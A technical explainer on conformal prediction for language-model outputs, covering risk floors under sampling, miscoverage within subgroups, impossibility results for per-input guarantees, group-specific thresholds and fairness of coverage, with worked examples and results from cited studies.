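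Ngnie proves in *CP-POL + PPI* that a test for new labels cannot work without structural assumptions about the data if it uses only an example's features. With language models, for example, ten identical samples look the same whether the repeated answer is right or wrong. The result doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, whose test uses label frequencies and is guaranteed to be valid but not to have a high detection rate. Even a test that always keeps the joker is valid.

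### Options when the target is infeasible

In the example with easy and hard prompts, miscoverage has a floor of 17.9% with 20 samples per prompt, so a 10% target cannot be met. The developer has four main options.

| Option | Effect on the guarantee | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | Keeps the 10% target with actual answers, if the floor falls far enough | At least 32 samples per prompt |
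| Looser target | Replaces the guarantee with a weaker one | Target of at least 18% |
| Abstention | Keeps 10% only if an abstention counts as a success | No answer for at least 7.9% of prompts |
| "Everything else" | Keeps 10%, but the sets that rely on the element rule out no unseen answer | Element in at least 7.9% of sets |

Of the four options, only more sampling can meet the original target with actual answers alone. But even 32 samples lower the floor only to 9.7%, so the system has to return nearly all of them for hard prompts. A user may prefer a smaller set and a looser target.

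Abstention and "everything else" both keep the guarantee by returning an uninformative result for some prompts. But if an abstention counts as a miss, as an empty set does, abstaining cannot bring miscoverage below the fraction of prompts for which no sample is correct.

The minimum abstention rate of 7.9% is the difference between the floor and the target, and reaching it requires a system that abstains only when no sample is correct. If the system can tell which prompts are hard but not which of them have no correct sample, it has to abstain on 22% of all prompts. If it abstains at random, it has to abstain on 44%, and miscoverage among the prompts it does answer remains 17.9%. If the probability of answering and missing is at most α and the system answers a share a of prompts, miscoverage among the answered prompts is guaranteed only to be at most α/a.

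The same percentages apply to "everything else", with the advantage that the user still sees the sampled answers. A physician can check five possible diagnoses even when warned that the right one may be missing.

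## Overall miscoverage and miscoverage within subgroups

Overall miscoverage is an average, so a system can meet its target and still fail often on some kinds of prompt. Divide the prompts into groups that don't overlap, such as subjects, languages or levels of difficulty. If group g makes up a share p_g of all prompts and has miscoverage m_g, then

overall miscoverage = Σ p_g m_g, summing over the groups.

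Conformal calibration keeps overall miscoverage, the average of the groups' rates weighted by their shares of prompts, at or below α, but sets no separate limit for any group. Suppose 90% of prompts are easy and have miscoverage of 6%, while the other 10% are hard and have miscoverage of 46%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 46% = 10%. The system meets a 10% target, but a user who asks only hard questions gets a set with no correct answer almost half the time.

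### How high a group's miscoverage can be

No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For a group with share p and miscoverage m, this means pm ≤ α, and therefore

m ≤ α/p, or 1 if α/p is greater than 1.

When the target miscoverage α is 10%, miscoverage can reach 20% in a group with half the prompts, 40% in a group with a quarter, and 100% in a group with a tenth or less. A group reaches its limit when as many of the misses as possible fall in it. The overall guarantee therefore limits miscoverage only in groups whose share of the prompts is larger than α.

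*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* gives an example with equal numbers of men and women, in which a method with a 5% target errs for 10% of the men and 0% of the women. It remarks that both groups could be unhappy with a stated error rate of 5%. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but never for patients under 25. By the formula above, those younger patients can make up at most 5% of the total.

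### Why a single threshold favours easy prompts

Calibration pools the scores from all groups, so the misses can come from any of them. If correct answers tend to score worse on hard prompts, those prompts account for a disproportionate share of the misses.

Suppose the pooled threshold in the example above is 0.70. Lowering it to 0.60 for easy prompts might raise their miscoverage from 6% to 10%, while hard prompts might need a threshold of 0.90 to lower theirs from 46% to 10%. The pooled threshold is then slightly too lenient for the easy prompts, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and much too strict for the hard ones. More calibration data would not help, because it would only estimate the same pooled threshold more precisely.

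Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that a single threshold can come close to the target in every group if the scores have similar distributions in all of them. Only the scores of the correct answers need to be similarly distributed; the model's accuracy can differ between groups. A random score meets this condition perfectly because it ignores the questions, so equal coverage across groups, like overall coverage, doesn't show that a score is good.

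A score that leads to small sets can make coverage less even. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) illustrates this by predicting Y from X, where the two are independent normal variables. The smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. When X is 0, the disc covers Y about 97% of the time. When X is beyond 2.15, the disc contains no value of Y, so coverage is zero. A fixed interval for Y would have given 90% coverage at every X, since X carries no information about Y. The disc is smaller because it includes a narrower range of Y at rarer values of X.

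With sampled answers, some of the difference in miscoverage between groups does not depend on the threshold. Each group has its own risk floor, which no threshold can lower, even one chosen for that group alone. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts and 20 samples per prompt, the floor was 35.8% for hard prompts and close to zero for easy ones. A system that meets an overall target of 20% in that example must have miscoverage between 35.8% and 40% on hard prompts.

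### Results with a single threshold

Ye and colleagues measured coverage by group for sampled answers. Their baseline is split conformal prediction with one threshold on a verifier's score, calibrated on all prompts together. They first simulated prompts with 50 candidate answers each. Every prompt had a difficulty between 0 and 1, and candidates for harder prompts were less likely to be correct. They calibrated on 10,000 prompts and tested on 10,000 others, which they divided into ten equal groups by difficulty. With a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% overall and 57.4% in the worst group.

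They then tested the baseline on answers from Llama 3 8B. For GSM8K's arithmetic problems, they sampled five answers per prompt and split the prompts into five equal groups by the verifier's average loss on those answers, where a higher loss means a worse rating. For TriviaQA, they ranked prompts by how widely the sampled answers varied and by the verifier's highest loss, took the higher of the two ranks, and split the prompts into two groups, with roughly the top 7.5% classed as hard.

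The last two columns below are calculated. They give the highest miscoverage the target allows in a group of that size, and the average miscoverage of all other prompts, assuming the same group was worst in every random split of the data.

| Data and target coverage | Overall coverage | Worst-group coverage | Share of prompts in that group | Highest miscoverage allowed | Miscoverage of other prompts |
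|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 10% | 100% | 6% |
| TriviaQA, 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% | 7.5% | 100% | 24% |
| GSM8K, 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| GSM8K, 90% | 90.4% | 56.4% | 20% | 50% | 1% |

In the simulation, which closely resembles the worked example of 6% and 46%, the hardest tenth of the prompts accounts for over 40% of all misses. Misses are even more concentrated on GSM8K, where the worst fifth of the prompts has more than 80% of them at the 95% target and about 90% at the 90% target. The miscoverage in that fifth is not far from the highest mathematically possible. On TriviaQA the hard group is small and has only about 13% of the misses, so the overall rate describes the other prompts fairly well, but it is still a poor description for anyone whose questions fall in the hard group.

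Lowering the coverage target widened the gap between overall coverage and coverage in the worst group. In the simulation, a target of 70% gave 70.5% coverage overall and 27.1% in the worst group. On TriviaQA, a target of 65% gave 64.5% overall and 43.0% in the worst group.

The GSM8K result probably exaggerates how hard the worst group is. A simpler baseline, which returned only the top-ranked answer to each problem, had 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group. The single threshold did worse on both measures at the 95% target, although its sets contained 4.73 of the five answers on average. This suggests that the verifier ranks the answers to one problem well but that its ratings are not comparable between problems, a weakness of reward models described earlier. The groups also depend on the verifier's average loss, so a threshold on that loss is by definition most likely to reject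 every answer for prompts in the worst group.

The TriviaQA grouping has a different weakness. Ye and colleagues describe it as part of the best setting they found for their own method, which varies the threshold with the prompt. A grouping chosen before any results were known might have shown a smaller gap.

### Measurement error in worst-group coverage

Worst-group coverage is the lowest of several noisy measurements, so it tends to be below the true value. If ten groups of 100 test prompts each have a true coverage of exactly 90%, the number of misses in each group follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The largest of the ten counts averages 14.8, so the lowest observed coverage averages 85.2%. The chance that all ten groups have an observed coverage of 90% or more is about 0.5%.

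The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger. The figures below give the expected lowest coverage when every group's true coverage is 90%.

| Number of groups | 100 test prompts per group | 1,000 test prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 88.5% |
| 50 | 82.7% | 87.8% |

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports such a shortfall for image classifiers with a separate threshold for each group. Worst-group coverage averaged between 85.6% and 88.4%, against a target of 90%. The paper attributes this to two effects of finite samples. The minimum of several noisy coverages is biased downwards, and each threshold depends on that group's calibration sample. The paper also simulates an exactly valid procedure 3,000 times with the same group sizes to find how low its worst-group coverage would be, which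 is a better standard of comparison than the target.

A developer without a simulation can use the binomial distribution. If its true coverage is 90%, a group of 100 prompts chosen in advance has a 7% chance of 15 or more misses. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one has that many is 53%. To keep the chance of a false alarm across all ten within 5%, the developer should flag a group only if it has at least 19 misses (coverage of 81% or less).

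By this standard, the gaps that Ye and colleagues found are real. Their simulation had 1,000 test prompts in each of ten groups, so chance alone would give a lowest coverage of about 88.5%, but they measured 57.4%. For five groups with a true coverage of 95%, the expected lowest coverage is about 92% even with only 100 test prompts each, but the lowest for GSM8K was 79.9%. The GSM8K figure is imprecise, however, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points between splits.

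Low coverage can also go unnoticed in a small group. A group with a true coverage of 70% has a 15% chance of showing 90% or better on ten test prompts. If a developer drops small groups from the analysis to avoid false alarms, the rarest kinds of prompt go unexamined, and the overall guarantee protects these least.

Averaging over the groups does not remove the bias. The coverage gap, a common measure, is the average absolute difference between each group's measured coverage and the target. If each group has 100 prompts and a true coverage equal to the 90% target, the expected measured gap is 2.4 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that this measure needs many samples in each group, and that such diagnostics are highly sensitive to how the groups are defined.

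### Groups chosen after seeing the results

An analyst who looks for the worst group after seeing the results will find one with low coverage even if true coverage is the same in every group. In the extreme case, the analyst can group the missed prompts together and get zero coverage. If the analyst instead divides 1,000 test prompts into ten groups at random, repeats this twenty times, and reports the worst of the 200 groups, that group's observed coverage will average below 82% when true coverage is 90% everywhere. Trying many keywords, topics and prompt lengths has a similar effect if none of them is related to coverage.

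Worst-case slab coverage is an established diagnostic that automates this kind of search. It represents each input as a list of numbers, projects the inputs onto many directions, and looks for the band with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a set share of the data. Braun and colleagues point out that it overstates violations when test data are scarce, even for a method with perfect conditional coverage. To guard against this, analysts usually find the band on one part of the test data and measure its coverage on another.

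Braun and colleagues turn this precaution into a general test. They train a classifier to predict, from an input's features, whether its set will cover. If the true coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better on average than a constant forecast of 90%. They measure the squared error of both forecasts on data held out from training. In expectation, the constant forecast's error minus the classifier's is a lower bound on the average squared deviation of conditional coverage from the target.

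In the example with 6% and 46% miscoverage, the constant forecast has a squared error of 0.0900. A classifier that can identify the hard prompts can forecast 94% coverage for easy prompts and 54% for hard ones, which reduces the error to 0.0756. The difference, 0.0144, equals the true average squared deviation, 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.36². A classifier that cannot identify the hard prompts does no better than the constant forecast. A difference near zero is therefore weak evidence of even coverage, particularly for text, where the relevant features may be difficult to extract. Braun and colleagues tested the method on regression and classification tasks.

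### No useful guarantee for every single input

Instead of measuring coverage by group, a developer might want to guarantee it for each individual input. The requirement would be

P(no correct answer in C(X) given X = x) ≤ α, for every x and every distribution of the data.

Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful distribution-free method can control miscoverage at each exact input when inputs are continuous, meaning that no exact value has a positive probability. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* extends the result to classification. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that works for answers of any kind.

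Suppose a method satisfies the requirement. Choose any input x and any answer y, however absurd. Now change the distribution so that with a tiny probability ε the input is x and its correct answer is y, and otherwise the data are as before. Under the changed distribution, x has a positive probability and its correct answer is always y. The set for x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α.

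But n calibration examples will almost never reveal the change. With probability at least 1 − nε, none of them comes from the added part, and the method then produces the same sets as under the original distribution. Under the original distribution, therefore, the set for x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like,

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, for every input x and every answer y.

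For numerical forecasts, this requirement makes the expected length of the prediction interval infinite. For a question with four options and a 10% miscoverage target, the sets must contain at least 3.6 options on average, which is no better than using a random score. The system described earlier, which returns all four options on a random 90% of prompts and none on the rest, meets the requirement with exactly this average set size.

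The result applies even if the actual data are simple and regular, because no calibration set can rule out an exception at an input it does not contain. Stronger assumptions about the distribution can rule out such exceptions. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* mentions a method that achieves useful coverage for every input by assuming a linear model with normal errors. Lei and Wasserman show that when the distribution is smooth enough, coverage at each input can approach the target as the amount of data grows. With either approach, the guarantee for individual inputs is no longer distribution-free.

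### Text prompts and discrete answers

The theorem does not apply literally to text, because prompts are strings of characters and a particular string can have a positive probability. If a prompt recurs often enough, the developer can calibrate on its repetitions alone. This is of little use for open-ended questions, because most prompts will not appear in the calibration set.

A version of the proof for discrete prompts shows this. Let the prompt x have probability q, and change the distribution only by making y the sole correct answer to x. The n calibration examples reveal the change only if x is among them, which happens with probability at most nq. The same reasoning as before then gives

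P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α − nq.

If there are 1,000 calibration prompts, the target miscoverage rate is 10%, and a prompt has a probability of one in a million, then the set for that prompt must contain any given answer with probability at least 89.9%. The discreteness of text changes the bound by only 0.1 percentage points.

With sampled answers, the requirement can be impossible to satisfy, even with large sets. If a system returns at most 20 answers, the probabilities with which different answers appear in its set add up to at most 20, so at most 22 answers can each appear with probability at least 89.9% (20/0.899 is about 22.2). An open question can easily have more than 22 conceivable answers, so no system with this limit can satisfy the requirement. An "everything else" element would make it possible again, but for every conceivable answer to a rare prompt, the set would have to include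 either that answer or the "everything else" element almost 90% of the time.

*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) studies the transition between discrete and continuous inputs for a related problem, estimating the average response at a given input. It uses the effective support size, which is roughly the number of distinct inputs that account for nearly all the probability. Distribution-free confidence intervals can shrink towards zero width only if the sample size is at least about the square root of this number, so with 1,000 examples the limit is around a million distinct inputs. The theorem concerns averages, not answer sets, but it also supports the conclusion that a very large discrete space behaves much like a continuous one.

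Smoothness is also harder to justify for text than for physical measurements. A patient's likely blood pressure changes little over a month, but inserting "not" into a question can reverse the answer. A developer can represent prompts as numerical vectors and assume that nearby vectors have similar scores. Whether this is true depends on the representation, and the calibration data can provide evidence for it but no distribution-free guarantee.

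If a multiple-choice question has one fixed answer, the model's option probabilities are fixed, and the developer has set the threshold, then the set either contains the correct option or does not, so coverage conditional on that question is 0 or 1. Requiring at least 90% coverage for each question would therefore mean that every set must contain the correct option. With sampling, the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on another, but for many prompts the result will still be nearly certain.

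### All groups above a given size

Barber and colleagues consider a weaker requirement that ignores individual inputs and very small groups. Miscoverage must be at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, whatever defines the group. (Here δ is a group size, not the tolerance for a bad calibration set.) They first show that a method satisfies this requirement if its overall miscoverage is at most αδ. For any group G with a share of at least δ,

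αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and X in G) = P(X in G) × P(miss given X in G) ≥ δ × P(miss given X in G).

Dividing by δ gives a miscoverage of at most α in G. This is the earlier formula, α/p, with a stricter overall target in place of α.

For example, to guarantee 95% coverage in every group with at least a tenth of the prompts, the developer can aim for 99.5% coverage overall instead of 95%. The guarantee applies even to groups that nobody has thought of. But a finite threshold then requires at least 199 calibration prompts instead of 19, and the sets will usually be much larger.

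For sampled answers, the risk floor must also fall below αδ. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, a 10% target for every group with at least a tenth of the prompts requires an overall miscoverage of 1%. Reaching it takes 77 samples per prompt, compared with 32 for an overall target of 10%. Hard prompts would meet the 10% target with 45 samples. With 77, their miscoverage falls to 1.9%, so much of the extra sampling protects groups that users may not care about.

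Barber and colleagues prove that a distribution-free method can do little better than keep overall miscoverage within αδ. The reason is easiest to see for questions with fixed answers and a system whose sets do not vary from run to run. If the system misses 2% of prompts, those prompts and another 8% that it covers form a group with a tenth of the population and a miscoverage of 20%. To keep miscoverage within 5% in every group of that size, the system can miss at most 0.5% of prompts overall, which is αδ for α = 5% and δ = 10%.

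The general proof extends this to continuous inputs whose answers vary. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it with an imaginary list of M examples, where M is much larger than n². Drawing the calibration and test examples from this list with replacement is almost indistinguishable from drawing fresh data, because the same item rarely comes up twice. Each input appears once in the list, with one answer, so any collection of input–answer pairs is also a group of inputs. The method must therefore achieve 95% coverage even in the collection with the most surprising answers, if that collection contains at least a share δ of the pairs.

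Coverage within every group of inputs is much harder to guarantee when the distribution is unknown. Suppose the answer is a number equal to a known function of the input plus normal noise. An interval that covers the central 95% of the noise has 95% coverage at every input, and so in every group of inputs, but it has zero coverage among the 5% of input-answer pairs that lie outside it. Someone who knew the distribution could use this interval, but a method that has to work for every distribution cannot, because its calibration data look the same as data in which the answers outside the interval belong to a fixed group of inputs.

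Randomization allows a slightly wider choice. For any c between 0 and 1, a developer can build sets with overall miscoverage of cαδ, return them with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and return an empty set otherwise. Within a large group, the original sets have coverage of at least 1 − cα, so the product is at least 1 − α. Setting c to 1 gives the simple method above, and setting it to 0 gives the system that returns either everything or nothing. Barber and colleagues' theorem is that, for continuous inputs, the average interval length of any valid method is at least

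the smallest value, over all c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(t) is the shortest average length with overall coverage t that is possible for someone who knows the distribution. Ordinary conformal prediction can come close to this length if its score describes the data well, so there is little room for a better method. The theorem measures sets by their length, which has no direct meaning for text. The step about collections of pairs does not depend on length, however, and holds for answers of any kind. For text prompts it is an approximation that works when prompts rarely repeat, and common ones such as greetings are exceptions.

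The difficulty comes from protecting every possible group at once. Barber and colleagues also study guarantees for a restricted family of groups, and measure the family's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can separate in every possible way. They prove the same lower bound for methods whose guarantee holds under exchangeability, provided that the groups can separate almost every collection of 2n + 2 points in this way. Groups defined as the points on one side of a flat boundary meet this condition in a space of at least 2n + 1 dimensions. With 1,000 calibration prompts, that is 2,001 dimensions, and a developer might represent prompts as vectors with 4,096. A guarantee for all such groups would then require sets about as large as those from an overall target of αδ. Guarantees are feasible for far smaller families, such as ten subjects fixed in advance,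 each with its own threshold.

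## Separate thresholds for named groups

A developer who knows in advance which groups matter can give each one its own threshold. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed this method in 2003. It is called Mondrian calibration, after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose grids of rectangles resemble data divided into cells.

### Calibration within each group

The developer sorts the calibration prompts into groups and runs the threshold rule separately in each one. A new prompt gets the threshold of its own group. The guarantee is

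P(no correct answer in C(X) given that X is in group g) ≤ α, for every group g.

The proof is the earlier rank argument applied to one group at a time, since a new prompt in group g is exchangeable with that group's calibration prompts. The developer must fix the grouping rule before calibration and be able to apply it without knowing the correct answer. Questions can therefore be grouped by subject, but not by whether the model gets them wrong.

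In the earlier example with miscoverage of 6% on easy prompts and 46% on hard ones, separate thresholds would bring both to 10%. The bound would also hold if the mix of easy and hard prompts changed, because it holds within each group. But a separate threshold can't lower a group's risk floor.

The main drawback of separate thresholds is the number of labels they require. Each group needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration prompts of its own, or 9 at a 10% target, so 20 groups need at least 180 labels. With only 9 labels, the bound is valid, but the group's threshold is the worst of nine scores and its true coverage varies widely. Coverage averages 90% but falls below 80% for 13% of calibration sets. If 1,000 labels are divided equally among 20 groups, each gets 50, and the standard deviation of a group's coverage is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 when all 1,000 set one threshold.

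Mondrian calibration also requires every prompt to belong to exactly one group. An Arabic medical question belongs to two groups, which may have different thresholds. Suppose half of the Arabic questions are medical, and the Arabic threshold gives 18% miscoverage on those and 2% on the rest, or 10% overall. If the system uses the medical threshold for medical questions instead, and this gives 30% miscoverage on the Arabic ones, miscoverage across all Arabic questions rises to 16%. The medical group can still meet its target if most of its questions are in English.

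When a question belongs to two groups, the more lenient of their thresholds can be applied. Both groups' bounds then hold because each set contains every candidate that either threshold would allow, but the sets may be larger than necessary. Another option is to treat every combination of attributes as a separate group. If the bound holds for each combination, it also holds for any group made up of those combinations. However, ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, which need at least 9,216 labels in total for a 10% target. Quantile regression, which the next section covers, handles overlapping groups without dividing the data.

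### One group at a time or all groups at once

The Mondrian guarantee holds for each group on average over calibration sets, so it does not ensure that any one calibration set will produce good thresholds for all groups. With 100 calibration prompts per group and a 10% target, each group has a 45% chance that its true miscoverage exceeds 10%. With 20 such groups, the chance that all of them stay within the target is less than one in 100,000.

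A developer can instead use the stricter guarantee, but if δ is 5% for each of 20 groups, the chance of at least one bad threshold can reach 64%, as in the earlier case of 20 independent tests. The Bonferroni correction requires each group's threshold to pass the binomial test at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. All 20 groups then have true miscoverage within the target with probability at least 95%. The correction divides only δ, so α stays at 10% for every group.

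The table gives the number of misses each rule permits in a group's calibration set, followed by the average coverage that results.

| Labels per group | Averaged guarantee | δ = 0.05 for each group | δ = 0.05 for all 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 (90.2%) | 1 (96.1%) | none certified |
| 100 | 9 (90.1%) | 4 (95.0%) | 2 (97.0%) |
| 1,000 | 99 (90.0%) | 84 (91.5%) | 73 (92.6%) |

The corrected test needs at least 57 labels per group, or 1,140 in total, compared with 29 per group when each has its own δ of 5%. With 50 labels per group, even a threshold with no misses fails. With 1,000 per group, the correction adds only about one percentage point of coverage, so the sets grow little. Bonferroni is close to exact for groups that don't overlap, because they share no labels and their tests are therefore independent. The exact level would be 0.00256 instead of 0.0025. The correction can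 be wasteful when tests are strongly related.

### A hierarchy for answering or abstaining

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use this correction in a system that either gives one answer or abstains. They control how often the answers given are wrong. This differs from miscoverage of a set because an abstention does not count as an error.

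The groups form a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and three levels of difficulty within each subject. Each node has a threshold on the model's uncertainty, tested at δ divided by the number of nodes. A new question goes first to its most specific node. If that node has no certified threshold, or the model is too uncertain to meet it, the question moves up to the next node. The system abstains if no node accepts the question. Questions from groups with too few labels can thus use a larger group's threshold. Lower nodes answer the easier questions first, so the questions that reach a higher node are harder than average. Each higher node is therefore calibrated only on the questions that the nodes below it did not accept.

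Salem and colleagues tested three open models on ARC Challenge, a collection of 1,172 science questions, with a 10% target and δ at 5%. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 500 times. Each cell below gives the result for a single threshold, then for the hierarchy.

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given | Splits with an error rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
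| Qwen3-4B | 84.9%, 47.8% | 7.0%, 1.8% | 11.0%, 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5%, 47.5% | 6.7%, 2.0% | 9.0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4%, 8.4% | 5.4%, 2.5% | 9.4%, 3.0% |

The hierarchy makes fewer errors mainly because it answers fewer questions. Salem and colleagues tested this by tuning a single threshold to answer as many questions as the hierarchy, then measuring how often the error rate in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10%. With either method, this happened in 1.0% of splits for Qwen and 2.4% for Gemma. For Llama, it happened in 2.0% of splits with the single threshold and 2.2% with the hierarchy. The hierarchy is still useful in practice because it finds a safe setting automatically, whereas tuning the matched threshold required knowing how many questions the hierarchy would answer.

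The Bonferroni correction accounts for part of the lost answers. Without it, Qwen answered 58.4% of questions instead of 47.8%. No split exceeded the target with or without the correction, because the uncorrected thresholds were already conservative enough for only five nodes.

The evidence covers a narrow range of groups. The ARC data had only one subject label, so the only real groups were difficulty levels, which Salem and colleagues defined by the same uncertainty score that the thresholds use. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of ten-option questions, Qwen and Gemma answered none of the questions.

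The formal guarantee also has gaps. The method tries 100 thresholds at each node and keeps the most lenient one that passes, without correcting for the number tried. This and chance variation in the test halves may help explain why the single threshold exceeded the target in more than 5% of splits. The bound for a higher node applies to the average over questions from several groups, so one group's error rate can exceed the target among the answers it receives from that node.

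### Pooling groups with similar scores

A developer can also merge small groups whose scores behave alike. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, test this in MACI, a method that removes doubtful claims from long answers. MACI combines confidence scores from three language models and normally sets a separate threshold for each group. It controls the probability that the filtered text still contains a false claim.

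Separate thresholds worked as intended in a test with three groups. Noh and colleagues grouped medical answers by their apparent risk of false claims, judged from features such as length and the use of words like "always". They aimed for 80% of the filtered answers to contain no false claim. An earlier method with a single threshold reached 84% in the low-risk group but only 73% in the high-risk group. Their method, MACI, uses separate thresholds and reached 79% and 80% in the same two groups, respectively. It also kept 64% of the claims in the high-risk group, compared with 6% for the earlier method. That gain came from a better way of scoring answers, since separate thresholds alone would have removed more claims from this group to reach the target.

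Noh and colleagues then divided the data into 24 groups. They summarized each group's scores as a histogram, sorted the histograms into eight clusters, and calibrated one threshold per cluster. This weakens the guarantee. Let F_g(t) be the share of scores in group g that are no higher than t, and F_c(t) the same share in its cluster. If the two never differ by more than ε, then at the cluster's threshold t,

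F_g(t) ≥ F_c(t) − ε.

Calibration keeps the average of F_c(t) at 1 − α or above, so the group's success rate is at least 1 − α − ε. For candidate sets, the same argument gives miscoverage of at most α + ε. However, ε is hard to estimate for a small group, for the same reason that a separate threshold for that group is unreliable.

In exchange, each threshold is calibrated on more data. If 1,500 calibration texts are spread evenly, each of 24 groups has about 62 and each of eight clusters about 187. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of the true success rate falls from 3.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Over 100 runs, Noh and colleagues found that success rates with separate thresholds were close to the target on average but varied widely. With clustered thresholds, they varied less but missed the target systematically in some groups. Some of the variation was probably measurement error, since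 500 test texts give an average group 21, which alone produces a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

The clusters should be chosen with data that is not used to set the thresholds. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reserve 30% of their calibration data for this step. At a 10% miscoverage target, any group with nine or fewer examples in the reserved data gets the threshold for the whole population.

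### Repeated correction for overlapping groups

Multivalid calibration is designed for groups that overlap. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) tests a version that starts with one threshold for everyone. The system finds the group whose coverage is furthest from the target, giving more weight to larger groups, and recalibrates the threshold for all its members. This can change the coverage of other groups that share some of those members, so the system repeats the step until the results on the calibration set stop improving.

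Liu and Wu used biographies that two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, wrote about 8,541 people. Like MACI, their method controls the probability that a false claim stays in the text. They formed 77 overlapping groups using one or two attributes at a time, such as sex, region of nationality and the number of facts recorded in Wikidata, a public database.

With a single threshold, the share of biographies free of false claims was close to the target overall, but the average error across groups was as high as 10 percentage points in some settings. Multivalid calibration reduced this average error for both models and all three confidence scores tested, and it kept about as many claims as the single threshold did.

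The error rose for some groups, however. With Llama 2 and a 90% target, it rose from 2.7 to 4.0 points for people from the Asia-Pacific region without an entry in the film database IMDb, but fell from 3.2 to 1.4 points for people with an entry and very many Wikidata facts. Errors of this size are hard to interpret in small groups, where chance alone can produce gaps of a few points. Liu and Wu stopped the corrections early because they found the stopping rule used in the theoretical guarantee too conservative, so their results have no proven bound.

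A stronger form of multivalid calibration requires the target to hold within ranges of the score as well as within groups. Noh and colleagues compared it with MACI on biographies, using three risk groups and a 90% target. Both methods came within about one percentage point of the target in every group, but the multivalid method kept only 1% to 3% of the claims, while MACI kept 23% to 28%. The single-threshold method guarantees less and still kept only 1% on the same data, so the stronger requirement is probably not the main reason for this gap.

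### Equal coverage and equal usefulness

Romano and colleagues proposed equal coverage across groups as a standard of fairness in 2020, but it may not help every group equally. A group for which the model is less accurate usually needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets may be less useful to the person making a decision.

Liu and colleagues study substantive fairness, which they define as similar improvements in decision accuracy across groups, compared with decisions made without a set. They used a language model in place of the human decision-maker. The model received each case with the candidate set and chose an answer, which could be outside the set.

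In the occupation task, GPT-4o mini read short biographies and chose among ten occupations. A separate classifier produced the candidate sets, with a coverage target of 90%. Separate thresholds for women and men raised coverage for men from 88.2% to 90.1%. The average size of men's sets rose from 1.70 to 2.03, and the share with a single answer fell from 60% to 29%. For women, coverage fell from 90.9% to 89.9%, and the share of single-answer sets rose from 62% to 65%.

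Despite the larger sets, decision accuracy for men rose slightly, from 78.9% to 79.1%. The effect was less favourable in two other tasks, where a model identified emotions from recorded speech or occupations from photographs. The table gives decision accuracy, but for the photographs it shows only the youngest and oldest groups.

| Task and group | No set | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
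|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from text, women | 80.4% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Occupation from text, men | 77.6% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Emotion from speech, women | 20.8% | 44.8% | 50.6% |
| Emotion from speech, men | 21.4% | 43.8% | 38.6% |
| Occupation from photographs, younger people | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| Occupation from photographs, older people | 65.3% | 69.5% | 65.4% |

For older people in photographs, separate thresholds increased the average set size from 2.9 to 4.3 of the 20 occupations and left no single-answer sets. Judging from the percentages, this group had only 91 photographs, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.

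For each group, Liu and colleagues divide the odds of a correct decision with the sets by the odds without them, adjusting for case difficulty and how often the decision-maker chose from the set. They measure unfairness as the percentage by which the highest group ratio exceeds the lowest, so zero means equal benefit. In the occupation task, unfairness was 6.9% with a single threshold and 8.1% with separate ones.

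That difference is too small to support a conclusion. When Liu and colleagues resampled the decisions 1,000 times, the measure averaged 9.0% and 9.7%. They report a standard error of 0.22 points for each, but this appears to be the standard error of the average across all the resamples. If so, the values from individual resamples have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of separate thresholds either, because Liu and colleagues tuned the score separately for each method. In a fourth task, predicting income brackets, separate thresholds increased the average set for white people from 5.4 to 7.0 brackets, while coverage fell from 90.5% to 89.3%. Raising the threshold on the same score cannot lower coverage, so some of the growth came from the change of score.

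### Evidence from human decision-makers

Cresswell and colleagues studied the same question in randomized trials with people, published in 2025. Liu and colleagues, who include one of those researchers, report the results alongside their own. Each table cell gives the measure of unfairness first for a single threshold, then for separate thresholds.

| Task | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
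| Occupation from text | 12%, 33% | 6.9%, 8.1% |
| Emotion from speech | 1%, 28% | 11%, 79% |
| Occupation from photographs | 26%, 51% | 9%, 38% |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made the benefits less equal for both people and the language models. The size of the effect differed greatly between the two, so results from a language model don't reliably predict how much a particular group of people would gain or lose.

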